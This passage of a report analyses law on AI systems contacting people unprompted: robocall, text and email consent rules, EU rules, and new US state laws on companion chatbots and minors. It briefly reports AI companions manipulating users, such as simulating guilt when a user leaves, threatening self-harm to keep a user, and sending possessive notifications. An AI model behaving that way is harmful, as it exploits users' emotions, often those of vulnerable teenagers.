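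Two of the four parents were warned, but four is too few to estimate a rate. If the accounts were a random sample, the true share of parents warned in such a test could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The result also doesn't show that North American families get worse protection. If two of the four accounts triggered alerts purely by chance, both would be on the same side of the Atlantic one time in three.

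A second set of tests helps to explain the misses. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, did get a disordered-eating alert on a paid account registered to a 13-year-old. But they found that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. On new accounts, testers posing as teenagers spent as long as an hour on these subjects, including suicide, and no alert went out. Waiting for a pattern avoids alarming parents over one odd question, but it misses teenagers who are already in danger the first time they discuss the subject.

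The October test can't show how often alerts are mistaken, because every question in it was about a dangerous subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 100,000 linked teenagers are in danger, and that the system flags half of them and 1% of the rest. It would flag 250 teenagers correctly and 995 wrongly, so four in five flags would be mistaken. Human reviewers can remove many of these, but review causes some delay and lets a stranger read the chat. A mistaken warning also does harm. A girl who asked a private question about her body may learn that her parents were alerted, and ask nobody next time. Alerting the police by mistake could do far more harm, so by Horvitz's rule police alerts need a much higher threshold.

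To measure both kinds of error, testers would have to add harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones, such as a pupil's questions about a suicide in a novel. Until someone does this, getting no alert should give parents little reassurance. With the invented figures above, and reviewers who forward every correct flag, getting no alert lowers the chance that a given teenager is in danger only from 0.5% to about 0.25%.

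## Laws on automated calls, texts and emails

Most laws on automated calls, texts and emails were written for recorded messages and junk mail, but they also apply to AI senders. Most set a default for a channel, either opt-in, where the sender needs permission first, or opt-out, where the recipient has to object. When an AI agent emailed Rob Pike to thank him, American law did not require anyone to get his consent first, though it would have required consent for a call to his cellphone in a synthetic voice.

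| Contact | United States | European Union and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Sales call in an AI voice to a cellphone | Written consent first | Consent first |
| Sales call by a person | Allowed unless the recipient has registered or objected | EU countries choose their own default; Britain mostly allows it unless the recipient has registered or objected |
| Marketing text to a stored list of numbers | Much like a call by a person, though courts disagree | Consent first, except for existing customers |
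| Marketing email | Allowed until the recipient opts out | Consent first, except for existing customers |
| Push notification from an app | No specific rule | Unsettled |

### AI voices under American law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (*Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* in the U.S. Code) bans calling cellphones with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior express consent, except in emergencies. The ban applies whatever the subject of the call, so it covers a friendly check-in as well as a sales pitch.

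In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone network, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the law on automated calls because no person is speaking (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024). The FCC also rejected the idea that a system able to hold a conversation amounts to a live agent. In 2020 it had already ruled that a call counts as prerecorded even when a human operator picks which clips to play.

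AI calls remain lawful under restrictions, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although some headlines announced that they had become illegal. A caller needs consent, which must be in writing if the call advertises something. The message must begin by identifying the business responsible, and a sales message must include a way to opt out.

The Act therefore requires permission, which Horvitz's rule does not. The Commission acknowledged that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but said people can decide for themselves whether to receive them.

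Requiring consent can block useful calls from clinics, so the Commission has exempted certain health messages to cellphones, including follow-up after a hospital stay, provided that the patient pays nothing for the call and gets at most one message a day and three a week. Voice messages should generally last a minute or less. The frequency cap is sensible, but the time limit is better suited to recorded messages. An AI system that asks how a wound is healing and waits for the answer will often exceed it, so a hospital planning such calls would do better to get consent at discharge.

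### What a small campaign could owe

Anyone who receives an unlawful artificial-voice call can sue for $500 per call, or for their actual loss if that is greater. A court may triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly.

Americans can also put their numbers on a national do-not-call registry, which telemarketers must check. Someone who gets more than one forbidden call from the same business within twelve months can claim up to $500 for each, and a court may triple that too. A business has a defence if it took reasonable care to avoid such calls. The do-not-call rules also ban sales calls before eight in the morning or after nine at night, in the recipient's local time.

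Suppose a gym has an AI agent call 1,000 people twice each on their cellphones to offer a membership. The agent speaks on every call, nobody has consented, and 300 of the people are on the do-not-call registry.

| Claim | Calls | At $500 each | If tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial voice without consent | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Registered numbers | 600 | up to $300,000 | up to $900,000 |
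| Both | | up to $1,300,000 | up to $3,900,000 |

The last row applies if people can collect damages under both rules for the same call, which at least one federal appeals court has allowed. The campaign cost the gym $40, at 2 cents a call.

Few people sue over a phone call, but lawyers can combine thousands of claims in a class action. Even a small risk of damages can make calling unprofitable. In the earlier invented example, the profit of 2 cents per AI call disappears if one call in 25,000 leads to a $500 award. Damages on this scale discourage mass calling, as the cost of human callers used to, as long as the caller can be found and has money to pay.

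Compliance costs little by comparison. Since 1 October 2026, access to the registry has cost $85 per area code, or $23,425 for the whole country (Rijo, 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*). The first five area codes are free, so a local gym would pay nothing.

The registry does not block calls from tax-exempt nonprofits, calls to people who have given permission, or calls to existing customers, whom a salesperson may call for eighteen months after their last purchase. The exception for existing customers does not extend to AI voice calls, because the Act states that nothing in the do-not-call provisions permits a call that the artificial-voice ban forbids. A company therefore needs permission before a voice agent calls a lapsed customer, even when an employee could call without it.

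### Texts and emails

An AI-written text message has no voice, so it needs prior consent only if the sender used an automatic dialling system. The Act defines that as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court read the definition narrowly, and software that texts a stored list of customers usually falls outside it. The main protection is then the do-not-call registry, but the right to sue over texts is uncertain. The Act defines a solicitation as a "call or message" but lets a person sue if they have received more than one "telephone call", and since 2025 federal courts have disagreed about whether a text counts as a call.

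The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a company email advertising to people who have never heard of it, until they opt out. The company must not fake the sender or mislead in the subject line. It must make clear that the message is an advertisement, and give a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe. It must honour unsubscribe requests within ten business days. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per email. Only regulators, state authorities and internet providers can sue, not ordinary recipients, so the gym in the example would run far less risk by emailing the same people.

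The difference made some sense when a call was a greater intrusion than an email. Language models weaken the case for it. A generic advertisement is easy to spot and delete, but a model can write each recipient a message that seems to come from someone who knows their work. The opt-out rule lets every sender send each recipient one such message.

### What has changed since the 2024 ruling

Courts have limited the Commission's power to tighten these rules. Comparison websites often treat one click as consent to calls from a long list of "marketing partners". The Commission adopted a rule requiring people to consent to one seller at a time, and requiring the calls to relate to what the person was looking at. In *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*, a federal appeals court struck down the rule in January 2025, days before it was due to take effect. The court held that the Act requires only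 "prior express consent" and that the Commission could not add to that. A person who asks for one insurance quote may therefore have legally consented to calls from dozens of firms.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute about advertising faxes, that the Federal Communications Commission's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not bind district courts in private lawsuits. Judges must interpret the Act themselves, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. The Commission's 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act will probably survive, since the word fits a generated voice on any ordinary reading and a federal appeals court described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023. The requirement that consent to sales calls be in writing is more vulnerable to challenge, because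 it appears in the Commission's rules and not in the Act.

The Commission has also changed how people withdraw consent. Under an earlier rule, due to take effect in January 2027, replying "stop" to one automated message would have ended all automated messages from that caller. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the Commission's September draft of the replacement, gives the example of a customer who stops payment reminders and so loses fraud alerts too. The new rules, which the Commission adopted this autumn with effect from 25 November, let a caller treat a refusal of one category of informational message as covering only that category. A refusal of a marketing message still ends all marketing from that caller.

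This resembles the separate permission for each kind of contact that the theory of interruption supports. Consumer advocates wanted callers to also offer a way to stop all contact, but the Commission has so far only asked for comments on that.

Another part of the same order is harder to defend. Callers used to have to honour a refusal made in any reasonable way. They may now name a single method, such as pressing a key, replying with a set word or visiting a website, and if they announce it clearly they need not process refusals made otherwise, according to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. The reason was cost, as banks and utilities had to read odd replies by hand. But a language model can understand "please don't ring me again", so this relief comes just as callers have less need of it. (For sales calls, a separate federal rule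 still forbids a seller to ring someone who has asked it not to.)

Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let political groups use recorded or AI voices in calls to cellphones without consent, within call limits and with opt-outs. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reports the group's arguments that the calls would reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the present rules dampen free speech. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, a statement for the National Consumer Law Center, objects that people would get more unwanted calls, some using deepfakes of familiar voices.

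Political callers also made a free-speech argument in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), where they challenged the cellphone ban because it exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but it struck down only the exemption and left the ban in place. Political groups may already call landlines with artificial voices up to three times in thirty days without consent, and the petition seeks a similar allowance for cellphones. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed the petition as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

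### Enforcement against AI callers

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice suggested that they save their votes for the general election. The Federal Communications Commission sent a cease-and-desist letter over the calls shortly before its ruling on AI voices (Cooley, 2024, *FCC: AI-Generated Robocalls Illegal Under the TCPA*).

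The Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which showed the number of a local Democrat. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle a case about its failure to verify them properly. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonation in June 2025. The episode shows that regulators can trace a crude AI campaign within weeks and punish it, but it did not test the consent rule for AI voices because the penalties rested on other grounds.

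In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sued Air AI, a company that sold software it said could hold sales calls in place of human staff. The suit accused Air AI of deceiving its own customers, mostly small businesses and would-be entrepreneurs. The complaint alleged that the company made false claims about how much buyers would earn, promised refunds that it did not pay, and sold business opportunities without the required disclosures. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The complaint did not allege unwanted calls or other harm to the people the software was meant to call.

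Neither case is good evidence of how often AI callers break the consent rule. A private lawsuit is the more likely remedy, but it works only when the recipient can identify the caller.

### Consent in Europe

Article 13 of the European Union's 2002 ePrivacy Directive generally requires the recipient's prior consent for marketing by email or by "automated calling and communication systems without human intervention". An AI sales caller fits that phrase well. For other marketing calls, such as those a person makes, each country chooses whether to require consent or give people a right to object.

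The exception for existing customers covers email, which in the Directive includes texts. A company that obtained someone's address while selling them something may advertise its own similar products to them. It must have offered an easy, free way to refuse when it collected the address, and must offer one again in every message.

Many users of AI products pay nothing, but the exception for existing customers may still apply to them. In *Inteligo Media* (2025), a case about a news website's daily newsletter, the EU's Court of Justice held that opening a free account can count as a sale if the free service exists partly to promote a paid one. An assistant with a free tier and a subscription looks similar, so its maker could probably email lapsed free users about the product without fresh consent. The exception would therefore cover many re-engagement messages, but cold outreach by email remains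 forbidden.

After leaving the EU, Britain kept these rules in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. The maximum fine used to be £500,000, which a large company could treat as a cost of business. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised it to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The British wording fits AI voices less well. The rule on automated calls covers "recorded matter", but a voice agent composes its speech during the call, so a seller could argue that nothing was recorded. However, the regulations also define an automated calling system as one that transmits sounds "which are not live speech", which suggests that AI voices are covered. It would also be odd to forbid simple recorded calls while allowing more persuasive AI ones. Parliament could settle the matter by removing the word "recorded".

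### Telling people that a machine is calling

A person can consent to a call without knowing that the caller is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design any system that interacts directly with people so that it clearly informs them they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

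That exception should rarely help a company on the telephone, especially if its agent says "um" and pauses for breath. The requirement to disclose at the first interaction also rules out the late disclosure that Luo and colleagues suggested to sellers after their experiment on loan calls.

American federal rules require an artificial-voice message to identify the business responsible, but listeners may still not know that the speaker is software. In August 2024 the Commission proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent and again at the start of each call. The notice, which has the same title as the February ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), would also exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a generated voice to make their own calls, provided the calls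 contain no advertising.

In the notice, the Commission asked whether existing consents to recorded calls should also cover AI calls. Large companies hold millions of these consents, given by people who expected a recording about a prescription or a late payment. A disclosure at the start of the call would at least let these people hang up on a conversation they had not expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes a House bill that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human, and would raise some fines.

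Disclosing that a message comes from an AI does less for people who already know that. A companion app that sends "I missed you today" easily meets the European disclosure duty, because its user installed an AI companion.

### Contact that the rules miss

A push notification reaches an app without using the phone's number, so it is not a call or text under the American Act, and it is not an email either. An app can send forty a day without breaking any of the American rules above. In practice, the limits come from the phone's settings and the company that runs the app store.

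European law may reach further. The ePrivacy Directive defines electronic mail as a message sent over a public network that can be stored until the recipient collects it. In *StWL v. eprimo* (2021), the Court of Justice applied the Directive's consent rule to inbox advertisements that only looked like emails. A court could extend this to a notification that sells a subscription. Extending it to "How was your exam?" would be harder, because that message advertises nothing on its face, even if the system sent it because the user hadn't visited for ten days. These laws classify messages mainly by content, but the best way to recognise a re-engagement message is by what triggered it.

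An autonomous agent's personal email falls outside CAN-SPAM for a similar reason. The law covers even a single message, but only if its primary purpose is commercial, and the thank-you email to Pike was not selling anything. EU data protection law would give recipients in the EU some rights against an organisation that ran such an agent, including the right to be told where it got their address, no later than in the first message. It would not always require consent, and it does not apply to private individuals acting for purely personal reasons, such as the owner of the companion that wrote to pen pals.

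The telephone rules can also restrict contact that nobody minds. Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to find a plumber, and it calls one on her cellphone in a synthetic voice to ask when she is free. She would be glad of the work, but the American ban covers any artificial-voice call to a cellphone. The call is therefore lawful only if advertising her number to customers counts as consent to calls from their software. The assistant would not need her consent to send an email.

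## Laws on chatbots and apps that call users back

The rules on calls, texts and emails mostly don't cover push notifications, which apps commonly use to bring people back. General consumer law does cover them, because it forbids deceiving customers through any channel. American states have also begun to limit what social media apps and chatbots may send to minors. Chatbot laws in Washington and New York take effect on 1 January 2027.

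### Deceptive notifications

The Federal Trade Commission treats a message as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that affects their decisions. The closest precedent for re-engagement messages is the agency's 2019 suit against Match Group, the owner of the dating site Match.com. People with free accounts got emails saying that someone had shown interest in them, and they had to subscribe to read that person's message.

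According to the complaint, Match had already flagged many of these admirers as probable scammers. It held back their messages from paying subscribers until it had checked them, but kept advertising the messages to people who had not yet paid. Between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of getting an advertisement for a fraudulent message.

In 2022 a federal judge dismissed this part of the case because scammers had written the messages, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what other people write. No court decided whether the emails were deceptive. Match paid $14 million in August 2025 to settle the remaining claims, which concerned its subscription guarantee, billing disputes and cancellation process.

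The operator of a companion chatbot would probably find that defence harder to use, because its own model writes the messages. The Commission would still have to show that a message misled people. If a companion writes "I have something to tell you" when the system has nothing stored to tell, the company's records could prove the claim false. Proving that "I missed you" misled people would be harder, since a user who knows the companion is a program may not take it literally. A truthful message such as "I'm here if you want to talk" is not deceptive, even if the app sends it forty times a day.

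The Commission can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. One unwanted notification does very little harm, and most users can turn notifications off. The argument for unfairness is stronger against an app like Linky, which made notifications hard to turn off.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure harm to children. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The answers could still be important, because outsiders can rarely find out what a company optimises its messages for.

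### Night-time limits

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act (2024) bars social media platforms from sending minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. about an algorithmic feed, unless a parent consents. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

California passed a similar law the same year. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) described it as building on a 2022 law that requires platforms to make children's accounts private and safe by default. From 2027, the 2024 law prohibits platforms from knowingly giving children addictive feeds without a parent's consent, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs law to protect children from social media addiction*. The law also barred notifications to minors from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours.

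A federal judge blocked the notification limits on 31 December 2024, the day before they were due to take effect, but left the limits on feeds in place. One of his objections was that the notification limits applied only to social media, so a sports app could still send a child alerts in the middle of the night. In September 2025 the appeals court upheld most of what he had let stand and did not revive the notification limits. The judge's objection could threaten any law that limits alerts from only one kind of app.

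Some legislators want longer overnight bans on notifications. The amended version of Illinois's *HB5511* would bar notifications to minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

Night limits are easy to defend under Horvitz's rule, because an unwanted message is most disruptive when it wakes the recipient. They block little useful contact, as long as urgent warnings can still get through. But they don't restrict daytime messages, and the New York and California laws target platforms with feeds, so they probably don't cover a companion app without one.

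### The new chatbot laws

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By July, twelve states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot law, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The laws in Washington, New York and California, along with one federal bill, deal most directly with unprompted contact.

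The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw minors into an emotional relationship or prolong one. These include "Reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship", suggesting that the minor needs to come back often, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found this last tactic in companion apps. Washington comes closest to judging a message by its purpose, so it does not restrict a reminder about homework.

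New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions or content regarding the user's emotions" if they go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. It also bans using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that the chatbot got from the minor "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session".

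The twelve-hour limit matters only within a single very long session, because a chatbot may not use what a minor told it in an earlier session, even one that ended ten minutes ago. The law doesn't define a session, which could make a big difference in an app where one chat stays open for months.

A New York law in force since November 2025 regulates AI companions and defines them partly by their asking unprompted emotion-based questions, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*. The state's new law forbids asking minors such questions.

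California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires default settings for minors that "disable push notifications", and only a parent can change them. If no parent account is linked to the child's, the notifications stay off. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or from suggesting that the child needs to return frequently.

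AB 2023, a parallel Assembly bill with the same title as SB 1119, did not become law. CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) shows that the bill moved to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 1119. SB 1119 passed the next day.

SB 1119 also requires an independent audit of each operator's compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that, though operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The operator must send the attorney general a summary and publish a shorter one. The attorney general may request the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The audit covers policies and internal controls, and the law doesn't require the auditor to count or read the messages children received.

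The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), goes furthest. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in March, and it went to the Commerce Committee. It would give the Federal Trade Commission a year to write rules banning all notifications from chatbots to minors, except notices that the user is talking to an AI. The rules would also ban "Generation of an output absent a user-initiated input". The next words, "or any form of solicitation of engagement from a user", are ambiguous. They could separately ban inviting users to engage, or they could name something else, besides user input, that must be absent for the ban to apply.

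| | Washington | New York | California | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | None unless Congress passes it |
| Systems | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship over time | Almost any generative chatbot that holds a conversation | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Chatbots that simulate interpersonal interaction |
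| Users protected as minors | Those the operator knows are under 18, or users of a product aimed at minors | Everybody, until an age check shows otherwise | Those whom age checks identify as under 18, or else everybody | Those the operator knows or should know are under 18 |
| Memory | No limit | Nothing personal from earlier sessions | Off by default, with exceptions | Nothing from earlier sessions |
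| Penalties | Those in state consumer law | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | – |

New York and Washington both exempt customer service bots, within limits. New York also exempts tools for efficiency, research or technical tasks, provided that they can't respond on other subjects. A general assistant such as ChatGPT responds on all kinds of subjects, so New York's law probably covers it even though its maker doesn't sell it as a friend. Coverage in Washington depends on whether the assistant can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", which is easier to argue for one with memory.

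### "How are you feeling today?"

Suppose Ines, who is 16, tells a chatbot at eight on Monday evening that her best friend has stopped speaking to her. She is miserable but says nothing about harming herself. At five on Tuesday, a notification appears on her phone: "How are you feeling today?" The operator knows her age, and her parents haven't changed any settings.

The message probably falls under Washington's ban, because it prompts her to return for emotional support. The operator could argue that one neutral question doesn't prolong an emotional relationship. It could also argue that the law requires only reasonable measures, so a single lapse by a careful company would not necessarily violate it.

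The message appears to break two rules in New York, because it asks about her emotions unprompted and follows up on something personal from an earlier session. Deleting the memory of that session would fix only the second problem, since the same question sent to every user would still be an unprompted question about emotions.

The operator would have two possible defences. The New York law defines unsafe features by what happens "during" an interaction between the user and the chatbot, and a notification that Ines never opens is arguably not part of one. The ban also concerns outputs that the chatbot generates, so it might not cover a line such as "We miss you" that a marketing department wrote in advance, though the line could do the same harm. The notification rules in California and in the federal bill apply regardless of who wrote the text.

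In California, Ines gets the notification only if a parent has turned notifications on. For users of 16 and over, like Ines, the operator may provide memory by default if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to subjects it has identified as risky. If her parents allow both notifications and memory, one question on Tuesday is probably lawful. A question every afternoon would be harder to reconcile with the duty to prevent reliance on the chatbot for emotional support.

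The federal bill would ban the message as a notification, and again as an output that no user asked for.

The answers change with the message. The table compares four messages to Ines under the same assumptions.

| Message | Washington | New York | California | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How are you feeling today?" as a notification | Probably banned | Banned, if it counts as part of an interaction | Blocked unless a parent allows notifications | Banned |
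| The same question as a greeting when she opens the app | Probably allowed | Banned | Allowed, unless it encourages reliance | Banned, if she has not yet written anything |
| A notification she requested about an essay deadline | Allowed | Unclear, because the essay may be a personal matter | Blocked unless a parent allows notifications | Banned |
| A notification with a helpline number, the day after she mentions suicide | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Blocked unless a parent allows notifications | Banned |

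The third row shows a drawback, because only Washington clearly lets Ines get a notice she asked for without involving her parents. The loss is small for an essay reminder, since her phone's own reminder app could do the same job. It is larger for something the phone doesn't know about, such as a change of room that the assistant reads about in a school email.

### Would a safety check-in be caught?

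Suppose instead that Ines had written on Monday that she wanted to die. The state laws mostly deal with that moment. Washington requires every operator to have a protocol for detecting such statements and referring users to a crisis service. New York's 2025 companion law requires the same, and the 2026 law leaves it in force. California has a similar requirement. A referral that responds to what she wrote isn't unprompted contact.

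Checking on her the next day is different because, in New York, the message would use information about her mental health from an earlier session, and neither rule has an exception for safety. An operator would have to follow up without the chatbot, for example by having a trained person phone her.

The safety exception in California's law only lets the chatbot retain information "necessary to ensure the child's safety"; notifications stay off until a parent changes the setting. If the operator decides there is a credible and imminent threat, it must either tell a linked parent, unless this could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must also tell the child if it is notifying a parent.

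This may be a sensible place to draw the line. The hospital letters in Motto's trial are the best evidence for contacting people at risk, and none of these laws would stop hospital staff from sending Ines such letters. That evidence doesn't show that a chatbot's message would help in the same way, and a chatbot that had already answered her badly could do further harm by writing again. Still, a fixed text approved by a clinician, with a helpline number and no invitation to chat, has few of the features that worried legislators. New York's attorney general can write regulations under the law, but probably can't use them to add an exception that the law doesn't contain.

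### China and the European Union

China's interim measures on AI services that imitate human personality and relationships have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 required a guardian's explicit consent before a minor could use an emotional companionship service. It also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. Companions had to let users leave easily and end the conversation when asked, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous chatting.

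Under the draft, the legality of the message to Ines would depend mainly on whether her guardian had agreed to the service. If she had spoken explicitly of suicide, a person would have had to take over the conversation and try to reach her guardian or an emergency contact. This is more demanding than giving her a helpline number, and it requires staff at all hours.

The European Union has no law on companion chatbots, but several general laws can apply to them. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that mislead or pressure consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made. Under the European Commission's guidance, continuing to use a service counts as such a decision, so the Directive can apply to a message that brings someone back to an app without selling anything. An annex bans some practices outright, including "persistent and unwanted solicitations"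 by phone, email or other remote media. If a company could foresee that a practice would particularly affect a vulnerable group, the practice is judged by its effect on that group.

These rules would probably allow the app to send Ines one "How are you feeling today?" message, but thirty of them after she had asked it to stop would be much easier to challenge.

The AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies to techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age. The techniques must also materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A friendly question falls well short of this. An AI companion that threatens to kill itself if the user leaves, as one of Chen and Hiniker's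 interviewees described, comes much closer, but the regulator would still have to show the likely harm and explain how the system came to write the threat.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that online platforms turn off push notifications for minors by default. The guidelines are not binding, and they apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so a private chat between one person and a model may fall outside them.

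The Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill such gaps, with rules on dark patterns and addictive design, among other things. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and member states must then agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to have to comply with it for several years.

### The dispute over these laws

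Supporters of the American laws cite the deaths of children. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam gave California's law its name, have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that New York's bill would keep chatbots from simulating companionship with children and hold companies accountable. Deaths like Adam's are a good reason for rules on how chatbots respond to users in crisis, but they bear less directly on notifications, because the harm the Raines allege happened in conversations their son was already having.

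The case for limiting notifications rests on weaker evidence. The farewell experiments show that emotional hooks hold people in a chat, but the participants were adults and the hooks were replies, not notifications. Nobody has published a trial that randomised companion notifications to teenagers. Turning notifications off by default is still a cautious choice, because a parent can turn them back on in a minute, while a bad experience with a companion may be hard to undo.

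Critics mostly complain about the wording of New York's law. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) repeats the Forum's example of a child who confides in a chatbot, which answers that it is proud of her for speaking up. It is hard to tell whether the law would treat that answer as support or as illegal flattery. The Forum also asks whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable.

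That uncertainty can be expensive. Suppose a chatbot sends minors in New York 100,000 messages a day, and only one in 10,000 includes an unprompted question about feelings. If each of those 10 questions counts as a violation, the operator risks penalties of up to $250,000 a day. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold to every teenager or refuse to serve them.

Brinsa replies that a policy shows little about what a chatbot told a particular child, so it makes sense to regulate the output. That is a fair point, but a penalty for each output works best when the company can tell in advance which outputs break the rule. California's "reasonable measures" standard is more lenient toward isolated errors, and its audits give companies a process to follow. But a company could have excellent documents and still run a chatbot that pesters children.

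Critics also say that children would lose useful help. In another example from the Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's memory rule may prevent the chatbot from warning her. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says that companies might have to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The exemption for research and technical assistance covers only tools that can't discuss anything else.

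The peanut case is a strong objection to New York's text but not to memory limits in general, because California's safety exception deals with it. Governor Newsom raised a broader worry in October 2025, when he vetoed an earlier California bill, saying that its broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products (Newsday, 2025). Under Adam's Law, children can still use chatbots for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits.

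Opponents also won changes to these laws. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State criticized an earlier draft for letting people sue and claim punitive damages, and the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California also dropped punitive damages, along with a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors, according to the bill history at CalMatters (2026). Families there can still sue if a child suffers actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, so Ines could not sue over one unwanted notification.

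Age checks also burden adults. In New York, an operator may accept a user's word that she is under 18, but not that she is an adult. It must offer at least two ways to check, one of which either avoids government ID or lets her stay anonymous to the operator, and it must generally delete the data afterwards. An adult who refuses every check gets the version for children, so a widow who wants her companion chatbot to ask how she slept would have to prove her age first.

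Washington protects only minors whom the operator knows about, unless the product is aimed at children. A 16-year-old who enters a false birth date then gets no protection, which gives operators a reason not to look closely. California relies on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, so each chatbot company doesn't have to collect documents. This seems the least intrusive approach, but the signal is only as reliable as the age someone entered when setting up the phone. An operator that prefers not to check ages may instead treat everyone as a child, but must then keep notifications off until it actually knows that a user is an adult.

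Tech:NYC also argues that the vague wording raises First Amendment problems. The ruling against California's night-time limits shows that courts take such arguments seriously even for notifications. New York's ban on opinions and emotional questions seems more vulnerable to such a challenge because it depends on a message's content. California's notification default may be easier to defend because it applies regardless of content and a parent can lift it, though it also singles out one kind of product.

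Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that Character.AI's output was speech. Even if courts decide that chatbot output isn't protected, companies can argue that the laws limit what users may read and hear.

These laws do little for adults who get unwanted messages. Even New York's law would not have applied to the woman whose AI companion sent notifications asking why she was with her boyfriend, once the operator had checked that she was an adult. Her remaining protections in the United States would be the Federal Trade Commission's general powers, her phone's settings, and any limits the company had set for itself.

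## How unprompted contact can be limited and audited

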